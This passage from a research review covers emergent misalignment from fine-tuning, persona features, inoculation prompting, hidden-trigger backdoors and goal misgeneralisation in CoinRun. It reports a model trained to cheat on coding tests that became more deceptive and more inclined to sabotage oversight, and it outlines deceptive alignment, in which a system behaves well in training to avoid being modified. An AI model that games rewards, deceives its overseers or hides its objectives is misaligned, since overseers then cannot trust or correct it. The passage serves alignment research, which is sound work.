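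This supports the view that fine-tuning revises the model's general picture of who is speaking. But the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it removed both solutions instead of leaving only the narrow one. Nadaf's measurements all come from one 14-billion-parameter model.

Wang and colleagues reached a similar explanation for GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, and found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in the training text. Several others responded to sarcasm. On their account, a network learns many characters from human writing, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters that would give such advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of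 Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates such features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that fine-tuning does not change a model's character wholesale. They measured how close each of 822 prompts was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and data. When they told a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference.

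They also rewrote the training data in another format without changing its content, for instance by turning medical advice into comments and return values in code. The rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions fell by 52.5% on average. This drop is hard to reconcile with a model that draws a single conclusion about its own character and applies it everywhere. It fits the two-weight network better, in which what the network learns applies wherever the features it was learned on are present. The malice scores are only a rough guide, since the grading model's scores had a correlation of 0.6 with a human's.

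Alternatively, fine-tuning may damage the earlier training that made the model well behaved. Zhang and colleagues collected answers to chemistry questions from a public forum and found that even the answers with the most votes caused some broad misalignment, though the worst-rated ones caused more. So some of the effect doesn't depend on the examples being bad. But lost safety training cannot fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found about as much of it after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

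### Putting knowledge back into the examples

The oldest remedy is to vary the data, and for language models one way to do this is to mix in good examples. Wang and colleagues kept the data set at 6,000 examples and changed the share of bad answers. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but for code, three quarters of the examples had to be bad. However, the toxic-persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though every test of behaviour still gave a score of zero.

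A designer can also change what the examples imply by supplying circumstances that account for the action. The course on computer security does this, like the blanket in the lamp experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant has a prior probability of 0.01 of being malicious, that a malicious assistant inserts a flaw into a program with probability 0.9, and that an ordinary one does so by mistake with probability 0.05. One flawed program raises the probability of malice to 0.15, and a second raises it to 0.77. If the user asks for a flawed program, both kinds of assistant supply one equally often, so the probability stays at 0.01.

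Inoculation prompting turns this into a general method. The designer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues first tried it by training GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions. The answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and either habit could have been the intended one. The researchers then tested the model on unrelated prompts in English.

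| Instruction added during training | Language afterwards | Capital letters afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Spanish | Yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | English | Often |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | Spanish | Almost never |

A one-sentence instruction thus determined which of two inseparable features the model learned. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour unsurprising, so training has less effect on the model as a whole. Likewise, in the coin calculation, training does not change the weights of a network that already predicts the reward correctly.

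They then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." to three data sets that cause emergent misalignment, including flawed code and unpopular tastes. This nearly eliminated the broad misalignment, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour without the instruction. A network can therefore learn the narrow objective, even though ordinary training does not produce it.

Whether the instruction protects the model depends on what it mentions. A similar sentence that mentioned writing code but not the code's flaws gave no protection. Against a hidden trigger, which makes a model misbehave whenever a certain string appears, mentioning "an unusual token" was enough, even without knowing which one. Mentioning only malice helped much less. A designer therefore needs some idea of the mistake beforehand, as does someone drawing up a list of candidates.

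Inoculation can also have unintended effects. In GPT-4.1, suppressing Spanish also weakened the capital letters, although this did not happen in a smaller model. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes a test in which the method kept a playful style and removed almost all of an unwanted brevity. The paper also describes cases in which the method overshot or had the opposite of the intended effect. More seriously, some prompts still bring back the broad misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could do this, even though they had never used that sentence in training and it does not ask for malice. They do not have a full explanation for this result.

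Context did not help in every model either. Nadaf fine-tuned his model on flawed code with and without the educational framing. The model gave misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases after training on the plain version and in 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found. The rates are low and he used a different grading model, so this doesn't overturn the original result, but it shows that the educational control is not reliable at every scale.

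Another approach is to influence the characters that a model knows before fine-tuning starts, by training it on documents that describe how the intended character behaves. Part of the evidence for this approach comes from Tice and colleagues (2026), who, according to Zhang and colleagues, showed that expectations about alignment from pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, continue to affect a model's behaviour later. Vetter and colleagues' discovery of villains in web text also supports the approach. However, it only shows which documents activate a feature, not that a model would behave better if designers removed those documents or outnumbered them with better ones. Fine-tuning can also undo part of a well-established character, as 6,000 examples of flawed code did to GPT-4o's character as a helpful assistant.

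### Human concepts and new situations

The same experiments also give some reason for optimism. A network that learns from screen images has to learn every concept from the training data, and "right" may be easier to learn than "coin". A language model has already been trained on text about coins, honesty and medical harm, so it may need only a small adjustment to learn an intended objective. Bad behaviour spreads quickly, which suggests that good behaviour could too. Wang and colleagues took the model they had fine-tuned on flawed code and trained it on correct code, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1% in 35 small steps. Training on correct health advice, a different subject from the flawed code, reduced it to 0.5%.

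Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, urge caution about such recoveries. In their experiments, a misaligned model also seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good financial advice, and later attempts to misalign it again failed. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again. The model had partly been learning how long an answer should be. Rao and colleagues used a smaller model than GPT-4o and different data from Wang and colleagues, so both results may be right.

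Human writing also contains many concepts that compete with the intended one. A designer who rewards helpful answers may want "what benefits the user", but "what the user will approve of" is an equally familiar concept and agrees with it on nearly every training example. Pre-training makes bizarre objectives less likely, but it does not determine which of two ordinary objectives the model learns, just as a language that can express both "the year" and "the last number" does not determine which one was intended.

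A network can also represent the right concept without acting on it. Soares compares this to people and natural selection. Someone can understand that evolution favoured sex because it leads to children and still see nothing wrong with contraception. Language models may be very good at inferring what somebody else wants, but this doesn't mean that training connects that knowledge to their own behaviour.

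Good behaviour in tests gives limited reassurance for the same reason. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but on other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Their method for reading the model's features did show that the toxic persona feature was more active than before, which was a warning sign. But they were looking for a feature they had already linked to misalignment, and they do not know how well the method would find an unfamiliar problem.

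In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described an extreme version of this worry, which they called deceptive alignment. A system with the wrong objective might behave well in training because it predicts that its designers would modify it if it behaved badly. Its training record would then be perfect, and more data of the same kind could not expose it. The CoinRun agent is not an example of deceptive alignment. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not show a network searching or planning on its own, and that goal misgeneralisation can occur without either.

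### Whether there is an objective to find

Anyone who says that the CoinRun agent "wanted" to reach the end of the level is inferring an objective from behaviour. Langosco and colleagues make this inference explicit by comparing two explanations of a sequence of moves. In the first, the system is an agent that pursues some reward function, with a prior over reward functions. In the second, it is a "device" that follows some fixed rule, with a prior over rules. They count a case as goal misgeneralisation if the agent explanation makes the moves more probable and the system still earns little of the intended reward.

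They tried this on a small grid. The probability of being an agent was 0.9999 both for a system that went to where the goal had been in training and for one that followed the goal to its new place. It was 0.07 for a system that got stuck when it started from a different square. The test works as it should here, but the researchers admit that it is usually hard to define a useful prior over objectives and that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments.

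The definition by Shah and colleagues does not use the priors. Under it, a system has a goal in some setting if its behaviour there amounts to doing a task well, whether or not anything inside it represents that task. For the goal to count as misgeneralised, it must also be easy to tune the system to pursue the intended goal instead. Several goals can meet this definition at once, so a sceptic may object to speaking of "the" objective at all.

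One of the CoinRun experiments supports the sceptic. The agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and was used only to train the actor. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and its estimate peaked just before the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor's behaviour fitted "move right" and the critic's estimates fitted "get to the wall", and neither fitted "get the coin". Before the wall became passable, nobody could have distinguished "move right" from "get to the wall" by watching the agent play.

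Li and colleagues take a similar view of language models. They object to explanations in terms of characters and prefer to predict how far a change will spread from the training data. If that succeeds, a designer may not need to know whether the model has an objective. The essay *What is narrow value learning?* describes methods, such as imitation, that produce wanted behaviour in a limited field without explicitly representing preferences. But its author expects that any method that reaches human intelligence will have to infer preferences, perhaps implicitly. If a system plans over long periods in unfamiliar places, its behaviour would be very hard to predict from distance to the training data alone.

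Other researchers assume that an objective exists and try to recover it. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained by reinforcement learning to avoid toxic language. A publicly available toxicity classifier had supplied the reward. They note that many reward functions explain such a model equally well, and they focus on pairs of answers that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or can barely separate. They require a larger difference in reward for these pairs and prove that this always shrinks the set of possible reward functions.

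The proof narrows down the reward less than it seems to. Doubling a reward doubles every difference in reward, so nearly all the rewards the proof excludes are scaled-down copies of rewards it keeps. The experiments are better evidence. When Patel and colleagues trained a model afresh with the recovered reward, toxicity fell almost as much as it did with the true reward. The recovered reward is therefore a useful description of what the first model had learned about toxic language, on prompts like those the researchers used to recover it.
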